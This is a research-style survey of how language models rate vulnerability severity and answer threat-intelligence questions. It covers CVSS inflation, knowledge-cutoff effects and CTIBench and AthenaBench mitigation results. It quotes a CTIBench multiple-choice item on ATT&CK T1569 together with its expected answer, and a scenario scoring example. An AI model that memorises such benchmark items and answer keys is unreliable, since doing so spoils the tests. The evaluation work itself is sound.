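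A low score is harder to justify than a high one because the assessor has to rule out every worse route an attacker could take, whereas one convincing route to serious damage is enough to support a high score. Bug reports rarely contain the evidence needed to rule those routes out, because researchers have little reason to list what an attacker could not do.

The Snipe-IT flaw's score of 5.4 is hard to defend because its short public description does not rule out that the missing check exposed every record in the program. Exposure that broad would justify a higher score.

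Feng and colleagues found that models did worst on types of flaw whose severity depends on such details. The five hardest categories included missing authorization, the Snipe-IT flaw's category, and unrestricted file upload, whose severity depends largely on whether the server will run the uploaded file. Half of the prompted and fine-tuned combinations got no more than 28.6 per cent of the file upload reports right, compared with 62.5 per cent for general access control, the category with the best results. But most categories had fewer than 20 reports, so their exact order means little.

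### Three ways of misreading a report

Feng and colleagues studied four reports in depth to find out why models chose particular ratings. They picked three at random and added the only one labelled None. They compared the models' explanations with the agreed vectors, asked follow-up questions and read DeepSeek-R1's reasoning. They found three recurring mistakes that plausibly explain the inflation, but they relied partly on the models' own explanations and did not count how often each mistake occurred across the 240 reports. Nobody has yet measured how much of the inflation each mistake causes.

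#### Possible harm read as demonstrated harm

One of the four reports described a path traversal flaw, which lets an attacker reach files outside the folder a program is supposed to use. In this case, the attacker could overwrite files. In the impact section, the researcher added that an attacker might use this to plant login keys or a webshell, a script for running commands on the server. The vendor and the researcher had both rated Confidentiality as None because the flaw itself disclosed no data. Every usable model rating was High. In DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, an attacker who can overwrite files can run code, and so can read data.

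An assessor has to decide where to stop following a chain of possible consequences. FIRST's user guide to CVSS 3.1 (2019) describes a web server that reveals the administrator's password to anyone who sends it a certain request. An attacker might use the password to take over the server, but the assessor does not know whether the attacker can reach a login page. FIRST therefore counts only the loss of confidentiality, which gives a score of 7.5. Counting a full takeover would raise the score to 9.8.

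FIRST does count the takeover in a second example, where the attacker already has an ordinary account on the computer and could log out and log back in as the administrator. The assessor can therefore include a later step when the known facts make it reasonable to expect that the attacker can carry it out.

#### Large harm read as a change of Scope

Models also treated severe damage as evidence that an attack had crossed a security boundary. Feng and colleagues tested this with an example from the CVSS 3.0 specification, in which a flaw in Microsoft Word lets an attacker compromise all the system files on a computer. The correct rating is Scope Unchanged, because Word and the files are under the same authority, the operating system. All eight models rated it Scope Changed. GPT-4o's explanation was that the attack crossed from the application into the operating system.

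FIRST's user guide gives a similar example. If a malicious document lets an attacker damage other files on the computer through a simple PDF reader that has no access controls of its own, Scope is Unchanged. But if a program in a virtual machine can delete files on the host computer, Scope is Changed, because the two systems control access separately.

#### Missing information read as the worst case

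Models often identified a report as incomplete and then gave it a higher severity rating for that reason. GPT-4o labelled this a conservative choice. Information was missing because a link was dead, the researcher assumed that the vendor already knew it, or the report was poor.

The path traversal report had such a gap. The flaw was in a library, which is code that other programs use, and the researcher did not state which programs would call the vulnerable function. Attack Vector should be Network if those programs pass it data from the internet, and Local if they use it only on local files. The reference label had one of these values and some of the models gave the other, although the report did not contain the answer.

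### What the mistakes would do to a score of 5.4

The published vector for the Snipe-IT flaw describes an attack over a network from an ordinary user account, with Scope Unchanged, Confidentiality and Integrity Low, and Availability None. Suppose a model read a fuller report in which the researcher speculated that an attacker might be able to view and alter everything in the program. If the model took this as demonstrated and rated Confidentiality and Integrity High, the calculation would be:

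- ISS = 1 − [(1 − 0.56) × (1 − 0.56) × (1 − 0)] = 0.8064
- Impact = 6.42 × 0.8064 = 5.177
- Exploitability = 2.835, as before
- Base score = Roundup(5.177 + 2.835) = Roundup(8.012) = 8.1, which is High

If the model also took this large impact as a reason to rate Scope Changed, the other version of the formula would apply, and the weight for Privileges Required would rise from 0.62 to 0.68:

- Impact = 7.52 × (0.8064 − 0.029) − 3.25 × (0.8064 − 0.02)¹⁵ = 5.758
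- Exploitability = 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.68 × 0.85 = 3.110
- Base score = Roundup(1.08 × (5.758 + 3.110)) = Roundup(9.577) = 9.6, which is Critical

If the researcher forgot to mention that the attacker needs a user account, and the model assumed that none was needed, exploitability would rise to 3.887 and the score would reach the maximum of 10.0, even though the flaw would be the same.

### A structured report and two newer models

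All three mistakes start partly in the text of the report, so Feng and colleagues tried a different report format. It separates what the researcher showed from what the researcher claimed, and lists what is still unknown.

| Part of the structured report | Ratings it informs | What it should prevent |
|---|---|---|
| The affected component, whose authority it runs under and what it controls | Scope | Reading large harm as a change of Scope |
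| The entry point, who controls the input and, for a library, a realistic calling program | Attack Vector, Privileges Required | Reading missing information as the worst case |
| Conditions such as settings, logins or an action by the victim | Attack Complexity, Privileges Required, User Interaction | Reading missing information as the worst case |
| The capability the attacker gains | Confidentiality, Integrity, Availability | Reading possible harm as demonstrated |
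| The effect that the proof of concept actually had | Confidentiality, Integrity, Availability | Reading possible harm as demonstrated |
| The consequences the researcher claims, quoted word for word | None | Reading possible harm as demonstrated |
| The facts that remain unknown, listed for each rating | Any | Reading missing information as the worst case |
| A summary of how the attack behaves, without exploit code | None | Giving away the working attack |

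They tried the format on four reports. Three had been randomly chosen for the earlier analysis: the path traversal, a command injection and a code injection. The last two flaws let an attacker run commands or code. The fourth report was new and was about a program that let someone change an account's e-mail address without entering the password. A language model that had not seen the reference labels rewrote each report in the new format.

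Claude Haiku 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5 then scored the original and structured versions. Opus, the stronger model, could run Python code and consult the CVSS specification, while Haiku had no tools, so differences between the two models' scores could come from the tools as well as the models.

Opus calculated every score correctly. A current frontier model also answered the Microsoft Word question correctly, though it may have remembered the example from the published specification. But Opus treated possible harm as demonstrated harm. From the original e-mail report, it reasoned that an attacker could change the address, request a password reset and take over the account, which the researcher had never claimed. Opus rated both Confidentiality and Integrity High and gave a score of 6.1. A stronger model can be more likely to make this mistake because it is better at working out plausible next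 steps.

With the structured version, Opus still mentioned a possible takeover but rated both impacts Low, and its score fell to 4.2. Opus gave 2.4 to an earlier structured version, in which the rewriting model had added that the researcher did not claim a takeover. Whoever fills in the form can shift the score with a single remark, and a researcher whose payment depends on severity might use the form to exaggerate.

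The other Opus scores that Feng and colleagues report also fell. The path traversal flaw went from 9.1 to 7.5 because its effect on availability appeared only among the researcher's claims. The code injection flaw went from 9.8 to 7.8 because the structured version described a local calling program. This moved the score further from both published labels, 9.4 on Huntr and 9.8 in the NVD. Haiku scored the structured path traversal report only 4.0. It counted the file that the demonstration had created, but not the attacker's ability to overwrite other files, which the researcher had not shown.

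The prompt also allowed the models to mark a rating as undetermined. Both did so for Attack Vector and Privileges Required in all three library reports, even in the original versions. The structured format increased the number of ratings Haiku marked as undetermined across the four reports from 10 to 26. It made gaps in the evidence easier to see, but rearranging the text cannot fill them.

### Severity ratings from Claude Mythos Preview

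A trial on four reports is too small to show how often frontier models inflate severity. Anthropic has a larger sample from using Claude Mythos Preview and other Claude models to find flaws in open-source software. These models work from program code instead of a researcher's report. They rate the severity of each flaw they find, and outside security firms check many of the findings.

On its disclosure dashboard, Anthropic (2026) compares Claude's severity levels with those of the firms for 1,868 findings, as of 2 November. The levels matched for 88.0 per cent of findings. Claude's level was higher in 169 cases and lower in 56, so about three-quarters of the disagreements were overestimates. Most of these were flaws that Claude rated Critical and the firms rated High. Of the 55 flaws that the firms rated Low, Claude gave 27 the same rating, a much better result than the older models achieved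 on bug reports.

The 88 per cent figure may be too favourable. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update from May, reports that reviewers had checked 1,752 findings that Mythos Preview rated High or Critical. They confirmed 1,587 as real flaws but only 1,094 as High or Critical, which is 69 per cent of the real ones. On the November dashboard, the equivalent share is 96 per cent. Later models may be better at rating severity. But the dashboard covers only findings that Anthropic has reported or plans to report, and Anthropic gives priority to serious ones. Findings that a firm downgraded are therefore less likely to appear.

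The gap is wider when the comparison is with the software's maintainers. In September, Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, looked at findings that both Claude and the maintainers had rated. Claude rated 91.5 per cent of them High or Critical, while the maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3 per cent. Maintainers know their software best, but some may be reluctant to call its flaws serious.

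Two cases in Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked by a human* show the model overrating flaws that an attacker could exploit only with privileged access. Mythos rated a flaw in Temporal Server, a program for managing automated tasks, Critical. The maintainers scored it 2.3 because an attacker would already need a privileged internal credential. Mythos also rated a flaw in the storage program MinIO Critical, but an attacker would need an administrator's token and could then only read data. MinIO's maintainers rated it Medium. Among 27 flaws with CVE records, Mythos overrated 13 and underrated one.

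Persuasive writing cannot fully explain severity inflation, because Mythos had no researcher's account to mislead it. Anthropic points to missing context. Maintainers apply project-specific severity rules, which the outside firms take into account but Claude cannot see. Older models similarly assumed the worst case when bug reports left out details.

### Is it right for a model to be cautious?

Somebody might object that these models are behaving sensibly. Missing a serious flaw can be far worse than checking a minor one, so an assessor who lacks information should perhaps assume the worst. The base score is also supposed to reflect a "reasonable worst case".

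FIRST's rules for libraries partly support the objection. If a library converts images, assessors should assume that some program will pass it untrusted images from a network, and so rate Attack Vector as Network. They should also assume that the library runs with high privileges if it might. These rules give assessors explicit assumptions to use, whereas Feng and colleagues hold that CVSS treats missing information as unknown.

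An NVD page archived in December 2020 describes a "worst case approach" to incomplete data, under which a flaw scores 10.0 if the vendor gives no details. Recent records include similar decisions, such as a case listed in NVD's *CVSS v3.1 Statistics for Tenable Network Security, Inc. as of 08/27/2025* (2025) in which an analyst changed Attack Vector from Local to Network because of a lack of information.

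NVD's *CVSS v3.1 Statistics for HackerOne as of 07/10/2026* (2026) shows a larger effect for CVE-2025-23168. HackerOne had rated all three impacts Low, but the NVD changed them to High because the available information mentioned no limits on the harm. Under the CVSS formula, this raises the score from 6.3 to 8.8. A model that did the same would be following the practice of the people who produce many of the reference labels.

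But FIRST limits this kind of caution by restricting impact to outcomes that the assessor is confident an attacker can achieve, which excludes a chain of events that is merely plausible. For libraries, assessors should explain their assumptions, because nobody can check a worst-case assumption that a model leaves unstated. Assessors should then rescore the flaw for each product that uses the library. If a product never calls the faulty function, its score is 0.

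Caution does not justify the Scope mistake either, because NVD analysts choose Unchanged, the less severe rating, when it is unclear whether an attack crosses a security boundary. For CVE-2026-54401, they raised Integrity and Availability from None to High because they saw no stated limits, but lowered Scope from Changed to Unchanged in the same vector.

A security team can reasonably assume the worst about an unknown fact, as long as it does so openly and consistently. Rating Low flaws High by misreading the definitions is different, because it can push more serious flaws down the repair list.

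The e-mail report is a harder case. Huntr's label was 8.1, which counts the account takeover, and the NVD's was 3.5. If the program sends password resets to the new address, an assessor may have good reason to be confident of a takeover. The attacker's existing access also matters, because CVSS counts only what the flaw adds. Opus scored the original report 6.1, which was 2.6 points too high by the NVD's label and 2.0 points too low by Huntr's.

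## What happens when the threat is newer than the model's knowledge?

Language models do not consistently perform worse on threats that appeared after their training data ends. On CTIBench, most models scored somewhat lower on newer material, but the samples are too small to establish a decline. A 2026 study found generally better results on newer vulnerabilities. A training cutoff should matter most when the prompt omits a fact the answer depends on. Existing tests separate that effect poorly from other differences between old and new threats.

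### New facts, changed facts and conflicting versions

GPT-4o mini's training data ends in October 2023, so it does not include CVE-2024-5685, a Snipe-IT flaw that lets some users raise their own privileges. If a prompt contains only the CVE number, the model can say that it has no information about the flaw or invent an answer. *Tug-of-War within A Decade* (2026) warns of such invented answers and notes that the CVE database changes within hours.

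Other facts change after a model is trained. The NVD raised the score of CVE-2025-23168 from 6.3 to 8.8, and a model trained only on the earlier record would probably repeat the lower score. In 2023 Microsoft renamed the group it had called Hafnium to Silk Typhoon, and a model trained only on text that uses the old name may not connect a new report with the group's earlier attacks. A vulnerability with no known attacks at publication can also come under attack months later, and it then needs a faster response, although its description may stay the same.

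A model can also learn conflicting versions of a fact. In 2023, attackers exploited a flaw in MOVEit, a program for transferring files. A malicious downloader called Truebot suggested that a group named Silence was responsible, but later evidence pointed only to another group, Cl0p. *Uncovering Vulnerabilities of LLM-Assisted Cyber Threat Intelligence* (Meng, Tang and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that still blamed Silence.

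*Detecting Outdated Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026) separates "stale recall", an answer that was correct during training, from "confabulation", an answer that was never correct. In its example of stale recall, Llama 2 named a former coach when asked who coaches Paris Saint-Germain in 2026. An outdated security answer may be harder to catch than an invented one, because an analyst who checks it can find old web pages that support it.

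A model's knowledge cutoff is approximate. *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem* (Thomas, Block and Goldblum, 2026) cites earlier research showing that a model's effective cutoff varies widely between data sources. A model might know general news up to its official cutoff but vulnerability records only up to some months earlier.

### CTIBench before and after the cutoff

Alam and colleagues split two CTIBench tasks, attack techniques and attribution, at each model's knowledge cutoff. The attribution counts below follow from the published percentages and the total of 50 reports.

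| Model | Technique F1, before → after | Correct attributions before | Correct attributions after |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.654 → 0.621 | 18 of 31 (58%) | 8 of 19 (42%) |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.342 → 0.333 | 2 of 4 (50%) | 20 of 46 (43%) |
| Gemini 1.5 | 0.436 → 0.526 | 9 of 26 (35%) | 10 of 24 (42%) |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.493 → 0.430 | 18 of 31 (58%) | 8 of 19 (42%) |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.181 → 0.137 | 3 of 12 (25%) | 11 of 38 (29%) |

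Four of the five models did slightly worse on techniques after the cutoff, but the largest change was Gemini's improvement. Alam and colleagues call the differences generally insignificant. GPT-3.5 Turbo's overall score on this task is 0.311, which is lower than its score on either half. A score calculated by pooling the answers or averaging over the items could not be lower than both, so the overall and split scores may come from different calculations.

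In attribution, GPT-4 Turbo's accuracy fell by 16 points, from 58.06 to 42.10 per cent. That looks like a large drop, but the standard error of the difference, which measures how much it would vary by chance between samples of this size, is almost as large:

- Standard error = √(0.581 × 0.419 / 31 + 0.421 × 0.579 / 19) = 0.144
- Difference = 0.581 − 0.421 = 0.160, or about 1.1 standard errors

The 95 per cent confidence interval for the difference in accuracy runs from a fall of 44 points to a rise of 12. If the two accuracies and the proportion of older reports stayed the same, it would take about 156 reports for the gap to reach the usual threshold of 1.96 standard errors. Llama 3 70B had the same counts as GPT-4 Turbo, but it was tested on the same reports, so its result is not independent confirmation.

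Alam and colleagues write that every model except the smallest did better on reports from before its cutoff, and conclude that memorisation helps to some extent. Gemini fits this pattern only when plausible answers are counted along with fully correct ones. By that measure, its accuracy fell from 76.9 per cent on reports from before its cutoff to 70.8 per cent on later ones.

A new report can also be about an old group. One report from April 2024 concerned APT41, a Chinese espionage group active since 2012. GPT-4 Turbo wrongly named APT29, although APT41 was old enough that it could have appeared in the model's training data. To measure the effect of missing knowledge, a test would need to separate reports on new groups from recent reports on older ones.

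Alam and colleagues also compared how well models identified the weakness types of vulnerabilities from 2021 and 2024. Four of the five models did slightly worse on the 2021 set, even though the 2024 vulnerabilities were all published after the models' cutoffs. This fits the task, since the vulnerability's description supplies most of the evidence.

### Better results on newer vulnerabilities

In a February 2026 workshop paper, *A Temporal Paradox in Software Vulnerability Prioritization*, Al Haddad, Ikram and colleagues tested the effect of the knowledge cutoff on a larger scale. They used 384 vulnerabilities, half from before August 2023, earlier than the cutoffs of all three models tested, and half from after 1 November 2023, later than all three cutoffs. The models were GPT-4o mini, Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 1.5 Flash, all small, inexpensive and now well behind the best.

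The researchers used Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC), the scheme from their earlier study of overrated risk. A decision tree combines the analyst's four judgements, known as decision points:

- **Exploitation:** whether attackers are using the flaw, or whether credible evidence of exploitation exists
- **Automatable:** how far an attacker could automate the attack, which affects how quickly it could spread
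- **Technical Impact:** how much damage the flaw could do to the affected system
- **Mission & Wellbeing:** how much harm an attack could do to the organisation's work or to people

For the first three, the reference labels came from Vulnrichment, a database where CISA records its SSVC judgements. The fourth depends on the organisation, so the researchers described a high-, medium- or low-risk organisation in the prompt and treated that level as the correct answer. They ran every vulnerability with all three descriptions and 12 prompting techniques, and repeated everything three times. This took 124,416 queries and cost about $275.

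They reported an F1 score for each of the 144 combinations of model, prompting technique and decision point. Scores were higher after the cutoff in 111 of them. The table averages the scores over the 12 techniques.

| Decision point | Claude 3 Haiku, before → after | Gemini 1.5 Flash, before → after | GPT-4o mini, before → after | Combinations that improved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exploitation | 0.03 → 0.09 | 0.60 → 0.66 | 0.24 → 0.35 | 35 of 36 |
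| Automatable | 0.21 → 0.18 | 0.55 → 0.66 | 0.61 → 0.64 | 28 of 36 |
| Technical Impact | 0.45 → 0.59 | 0.62 → 0.63 | 0.52 → 0.59 | 30 of 36 |
| Mission & Wellbeing | 0.23 → 0.25 | 0.40 → 0.36 | 0.24 → 0.24 | 18 of 36 |

The overall average rose from 0.393 to 0.437. The best single result was Gemini's 0.82 on Exploitation after the cutoff, up from 0.77, with a prompt that included worked reasoning. The prompting technique often mattered far more than the date. On older vulnerabilities, GPT-4o mini's Exploitation score ranged from 0.09 to 0.59 across techniques.

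The overall rise has a p-value of 0.075, above the usual 0.05 threshold, and a 95 per cent confidence interval from −0.005 to 0.093. This calculation treats the 144 combinations as independent observations, but they all use the same two sets of 192 vulnerabilities. If the newer set happened to be easier, most combinations would improve for that reason alone. The improvement in 111 of the 144 is therefore weaker evidence of a general effect than it would be if the combinations were independent.

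### Are outdated records the cause?

Al Haddad and colleagues suggest that old records interfere with the model's assessment. For a vulnerability from before the training cutoff, the training data may include early reports, interim classifications and later corrections. The model may have memorized some of these and give them more weight than the evidence in the prompt. For a newer vulnerability, it has only the prompt to use.

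The results partly fit this explanation. Scores improved most consistently on Exploitation, the judgement of whether attackers exploit a flaw, which is the one most likely to change over time. But the researchers could not inspect the three companies' training data or check which records a model had learned. Other differences between the two sets could also have raised the scores.

One is how often each answer is the correct one. Suppose a model correctly classifies 70 per cent of the flaws whose exploitation an attacker could automate and 70 per cent of the rest. If half of all flaws are automatable, its F1 score for "yes" is 0.70. If only a fifth are, the score falls to 0.48, although the model is no worse at the task. If the scores for "yes" and "no" were averaged, the average would fall only to 0.64. Al Haddad and colleagues do not report how often each answer was the correct one before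 and after the cutoff. The proportions could well differ, because CISA opened Vulnrichment only in 2024 and may have had particular reasons for adding older flaws.

The prompts for newer and older vulnerabilities may also differ in how much information they contain. All 384 vulnerabilities had a CVE description, but only 256 had an entry from AttackerKB, a site where security professionals discuss vulnerabilities, and only 109 had an advisory from the Zero Day Initiative, a bug bounty programme. The researchers do not break these numbers down by period. If the newer vulnerabilities had more of this material, the models would have had more evidence for assessing them.

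Old records also contain information that nobody had when the flaw first appeared. To address this, *ThreatLens* (2026), a study of how to rank urgent vulnerabilities, removes CVE numbers, dates and database fields that are likely to change. But it does not reconstruct each entry as it stood at the time, so its data are not a perfect historical record.

The reference labels could be wrong more often for older flaws. Vulnrichment lists no exploitation for CVE-2019-2861, but Exploit-DB, a public archive of attack code, has at least a proof of concept for it. A model that had learned of the attack code in training and answered accordingly would be marked wrong. Older flaws have had more time to attract public attack code, so such errors would lower Exploitation scores for flaws from before the cutoff even if the model's knowledge were correct.

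Mission & Wellbeing offers a partial check on these explanations. The prompt describes the organisation, so outdated vulnerability records should hardly affect the answer. The mix of correct answers is also the same in both periods, because every vulnerability appears with all three organisations. Yet Gemini's score fell after the cutoff with all 12 prompting techniques, by an average of 0.044, which is as large as the overall rise that the researchers set out to explain. Some other difference between the two sets of vulnerabilities can therefore change scores by this much.

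The study is good evidence that these three models did not generally perform worse on newer vulnerabilities when the prompt included information about them. It does not establish that outdated training data caused the improvement. Al Haddad and colleagues propose training an open model on carefully selected data, which would let researchers control which records were in its training data.

### Conflicting sources and unfamiliar attacks

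Meng and colleagues looked for the causes of errors across 28 tasks, from linking an alert to a known vulnerability to writing a response plan. They tested eight general-purpose models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5, and seven models specialised in cybersecurity. They sorted the failures into three broad categories with 15 subtypes:

| Type of failure | General-purpose models (%) | Security models (%) |
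|---|---|---|
| **Contradictory knowledge** | 35.93 | 26.35 |
| Confusing old and recent evidence | 17.53 | 9.66 |
| Conflicting reports of an attack | 25.44 | 18.77 |
| **Limited generalisation** | 33.72 | 31.05 |
| Falling back on common patterns | 22.71 | 24.05 |
| Missing a new kind of attack | 22.26 | 28.26 |
| **Spurious correlation** | 20.42 | 11.64 |

The percentages are shares of the whole dataset and cannot be added together, because one case can have several failures. The table includes only the subtypes most relevant to outdated knowledge.

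Contradictory knowledge occurs when sources disagree. In 2021, for instance, some advisories on the Hafnium attacks on Microsoft Exchange stated the patches fully dealt with the threat, while others warned that attackers' webshells could remain on a server after patching. A system that retrieved both kinds of advisory for Qwen gave false assurance that patching was enough.

Limited generalisation means a model applies a familiar pattern to an unfamiliar attack. In the MOVEit case, one model predicted the usual ransomware attack on a single victim and missed how far the damage would spread through companies' suppliers. Cyber-Zero, a security model, gave outdated advice on another vulnerability after attackers had moved to a newer downloader, BumbleBee.

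Spurious correlation has less to do with time. A model may connect two things because they appear in the same report, or blame a group because the attack used a server the group once used. For example, a single Microsoft bulletin can list dozens of vulnerabilities, and when a report cited one of them, GPT-5 wrongly inferred that the same attackers had exploited them all.

The security models confused old and recent evidence less often than the general-purpose models, but they missed new kinds of attack more often. Meng and colleagues attribute this to the security models' narrower training. Many of them are also much smaller than GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of specialisation from that of size.

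The categories describe what went wrong more reliably than why. A case counts as a confusion of old and recent evidence if, for example, the model gives 2022 as the date of the first attack and the advisory gives June 2024. The model might have learned conflicting accounts, but it could also have misread the advisory or invented the date. The prompt supplied source documents and told the models to use only those, so some of the conflicts may have been in the documents rather than in what the models had learned.

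Four language models did most of the sorting, and three were also among the models tested. People checked only the cases on which the four models disagreed or changed their answers, which were fewer than 2 per cent of the cases at this stage. The resulting shares were close to those from human annotation (13.86 against 13.98 per cent for confusion of old and recent evidence), but similar totals do not prove that people and models sorted individual cases the same way.

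A follow-up experiment gives better evidence about causes. When the researchers improved the retrieved evidence, for instance by favouring recent sources and adding dates, the share of cases in which general-purpose models confused old and recent evidence fell from 17.53 to 4.25 per cent. Failures on new kinds of attack fell much less, from 22.26 to 19.56 per cent. Current documents can correct an outdated fact, but even with them a model may interpret a new attack as if it were an old one.

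### Do models notice that their knowledge is old?

A knowledge cutoff would be less dangerous if models could reliably detect when an answer might be out of date. The closest evidence from 2026, on general knowledge and programming, is not encouraging.

*Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (2026) reports that models have no consistent notion of the current year. After fine-tuning on example answers, the models behaved on two tests as if the current year were within one year of the end of their training data. Existing methods can update the year a model gives when asked, but they are less able to change the less explicit sense of time it picks up from language during its initial training. A model that treats its cutoff year as the present may describe a vulnerability's status as current when it has since changed. Putting today's date in the prompt may not be enough to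 correct this.

A model may also fail to use information that was public before its training cutoff. *Correct Code, Vulnerable Dependencies* (2026) examines which versions of software libraries ten models specify when they write code. Many of those versions had known vulnerabilities, covering 1,410 different CVEs. Across all models, 81.8 per cent of the CVEs in the chosen versions were public before the model's cutoff. The share ranged from 72 per cent for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 91 per cent for Qwen3.5-397B.

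The cutoff can therefore explain less than a fifth of these cases. In the others, the models specified the vulnerable version even though the warning was already public. They may never have learned the warning, or they may have followed the many older code examples that use that version. Because the task was to write code, the experiment does not show whether the models would have identified the danger if asked about it directly.

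### Which tasks should a cutoff harm?

The effect of a cutoff should depend on what the prompt supplies and on how quickly the remaining facts change.

| Task | What can go out of date | Likely harm from a cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| Severity from a description | The CVSS rules, when a new version appears | Small while the rules stay the same |
| Weakness type from a description | CWE categories and the way analysts apply them | Small |
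| Attack technique | Techniques and their numbers | Small if the prompt includes a current list, larger if it does not |
| Attribution | Groups, their names and their tools | Small for familiar groups, large for new ones |
| Mitigation | The defences that ATT&CK links to a technique | Potentially large without the current list |
| Current exploitation | Attacks since the cutoff | Large without current reports |

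These are expectations based on how the tasks work, and the evidence for them is uneven. The comparison of weakness types from 2021 and 2024 directly supports the second row. CTIBench is too small to settle the question for attribution. Thomas and colleagues cite research showing that the fall in performance after a cutoff depends on how the test was built, so a result from one benchmark may not hold on another.

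Even tasks that a model's knowledge cutoff should barely affect can change over time. Alam and colleagues chose CVSS 3 for CTIBench partly because version 4.0 was released only in November 2023 and some models might not know it well. A model asked for a version 4.0 score could assess the flaw correctly but still give the wrong answer by applying the old rules.

Analysts' habits and the software they describe change too. Thomas and colleagues rebuilt CTIBench's weakness and severity tasks with vulnerabilities sorted by publication date, covering 2017 to 2025 for weakness types and 2019 to 2025 for severity. They then fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on a fixed number of weakness-type examples, taken either from all earlier years or from the latest year alone. Training on the latest year alone gave higher accuracy on the following year's vulnerabilities, by 2.63 percentage points on average. The gain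 appeared in every test year from 2022 to 2025, including for vulnerabilities published before Llama 3.1's cutoff, so missing facts alone cannot explain it.

To measure performance on new threats, researchers have to keep the training and test periods apart. Dixit and colleagues therefore excluded an existing severity model, VLAI, from their comparison. Its developers had split vulnerabilities between training and testing at random, and the data included records from 2024, the year Dixit and colleagues used for their own test. VLAI might have done well on those records because it had memorized them. Even a record outside the training data can resemble one in it, because many descriptions mention the same products.

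## Why are answers about mitigation weak, and do proposed fixes work?

All five models tested on CTIBench got the same 293 of its 2,500 multiple-choice questions wrong. Alam and colleagues inspected these questions and found that they concerned mitigations and attackers' tools and techniques. A model may get such a question wrong only because it has not memorised an entry in ATT&CK, and its practical advice could still be sound.

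Tests of patches, which are code changes meant to remove a flaw, come closer to measuring practical value. In two tests from autumn 2026, the best systems' patches stopped the known crash at least 90 per cent of the time, but about a third to two-fifths of those patches failed stricter checks.

### The questions that every model missed

The overlap between the five models is far too large to be chance. Their error rates on these questions ranged from 29.0 per cent for GPT-4 Turbo to 45.9 per cent for GPT-3.5 Turbo. If their errors were unrelated, multiplying the five rates would give the share of questions that all of them missed:

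- 0.290 × 0.459 × 0.346 × 0.343 × 0.387 = 0.0061
- 0.0061 × 2,500 = about 15 questions

The actual number is almost twenty times higher, so these questions must have something in common that makes models fail. They may depend on facts that are rare in training data, have options that are hard to tell apart, or have a wrong answer in the key.

Alam and colleagues give no accuracy figures by category, so the study does not show that models do worse on mitigation than on other subjects. About 63 per cent of the questions come from MITRE's material, and ATT&CK's pages list many mitigations, tools and techniques, so even a random sample of the test would contain many questions about them.

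Two other results suggest that memory is the main difficulty. Models generally did better on questions from CWE than from ATT&CK, which changes more often. Telling the models to reason before answering also brought no consistent benefit, and reasoning is little help to a model that never learned which mitigation MITRE links to a technique. GPT-3.5 Turbo improved from 54.1 to 59.2 per cent, but the smaller Llama 3 model fell from 61.3 to 55.8 per cent, and the other three changed by less than one point.

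### A mitigation question in detail

One of the 293 questions is which ATT&CK mitigation can help prevent attackers from "creating or interacting with system services using a lower permission level". System services are programs that run in the background, often with more rights than an ordinary user. The expected answer is Privileged Account Management.

The question is based on ATT&CK's entry for technique T1569, System Services. A copy of that entry, Y-Security's *T1569 System Services* (2020), lists three of the four options as mitigations.

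| Option | Does ATT&CK list it for T1569? | ATT&CK's advice |
|---|---|---|
| Behavior Prevention on Endpoint | Yes | Turn on Windows rules that block processes created by PsExec, a tool for running programs on other computers |
| Malware Detection | No | None |
| Privileged Account Management (expected answer) | Yes | Prevent users with few rights from creating or interacting with services that have more rights |
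| Restrict File and Directory Permissions | Yes | Prevent users with few rights from replacing or changing the program files of such services |

The question closely follows the wording of the third entry, which also appears in MITRE's *Privileged Account Management* (2019). Answering it requires recalling which heading MITRE uses for each of two similar pieces of advice. The names of the headings don't help much, since the advice is about permissions and only the fourth option contains the word "Permissions". *Service Execution Mitigation*, an older entry that MITRE has since retired, contained both pieces of advice.

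The expected answer is still the best match, because the question is about creating services and the fourth option protects program files. But a security team would have good reason to do both. A model that chose the fourth option would have recommended a defence MITRE lists against this technique, yet received no credit. One example is not enough to tell how many of the other 292 questions have the same problem, although another, about which tool can use PowerShell to find e-mail accounts, also depends on a single catalogue entry.

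### Mitigation scores on AthenaBench

The 500 scenarios in AthenaBench's mitigation task are harder because they have no answer options, so a model has to recall the mitigation numbers. The table shows Alam and colleagues' results on this task and on the attack technique task, which uses the same kind of scenario.

| Model | Mitigation, F1 (%) | Attack technique, accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 32.6 | 76.0 |
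| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 28.4 | 76.2 |
| GPT-4o | 20.2 | 51.6 |
| GPT-4 | 15.1 | 35.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 13.4 | 51.6 |
| Llama 3 70B | 11.1 | 31.6 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 11.1 | 30.4 |
| Qwen3 14B | 7.0 | 19.4 |
| Llama-Primus-Merged (extra security training) | 6.6 | 33.8 |
| Qwen3 8B | 5.5 | 11.8 |
| Qwen3 4B | 4.8 | 5.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.6 | 16.4 |

F1 combines precision, the share of the model's answers that are right, with recall, the share of the expected answers that the model gave. ATT&CK lists four mitigations for the scenario about the Windows scheduling command. Suppose a model answers M1026, which is one of the four, and M1040, which is not:

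- Precision = 1/2
- Recall = 1/4
- F1 = 2 × (1/2 × 1/4) / (1/2 + 1/4) = 1/3, or 33 per cent

GPT-5's average is close to this. But F1 also penalises omissions heavily, so a model that answered only M1026 would score just 40 per cent despite making no false recommendation.

It is also unclear how many mitigations the models interpreted the prompt as requiring. The published prompt specifies exactly four, but its example of the answer format contains two, and GPT-5's published sample answer contains one.

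Misunderstanding the attack probably explains only part of the low scores. GPT-5 named the right technique for 76 per cent of similar scenarios, which suggests that it often understood what the intruder had done but could not reproduce MITRE's list of defences. Accuracy and F1 are different measures, so the gap between 76.0 and 32.6 does not measure this failure exactly. GPT-5's mitigation score of 51.9 per cent with web search also suggests that it had trouble reproducing the list.

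### Does a low score mean bad advice?

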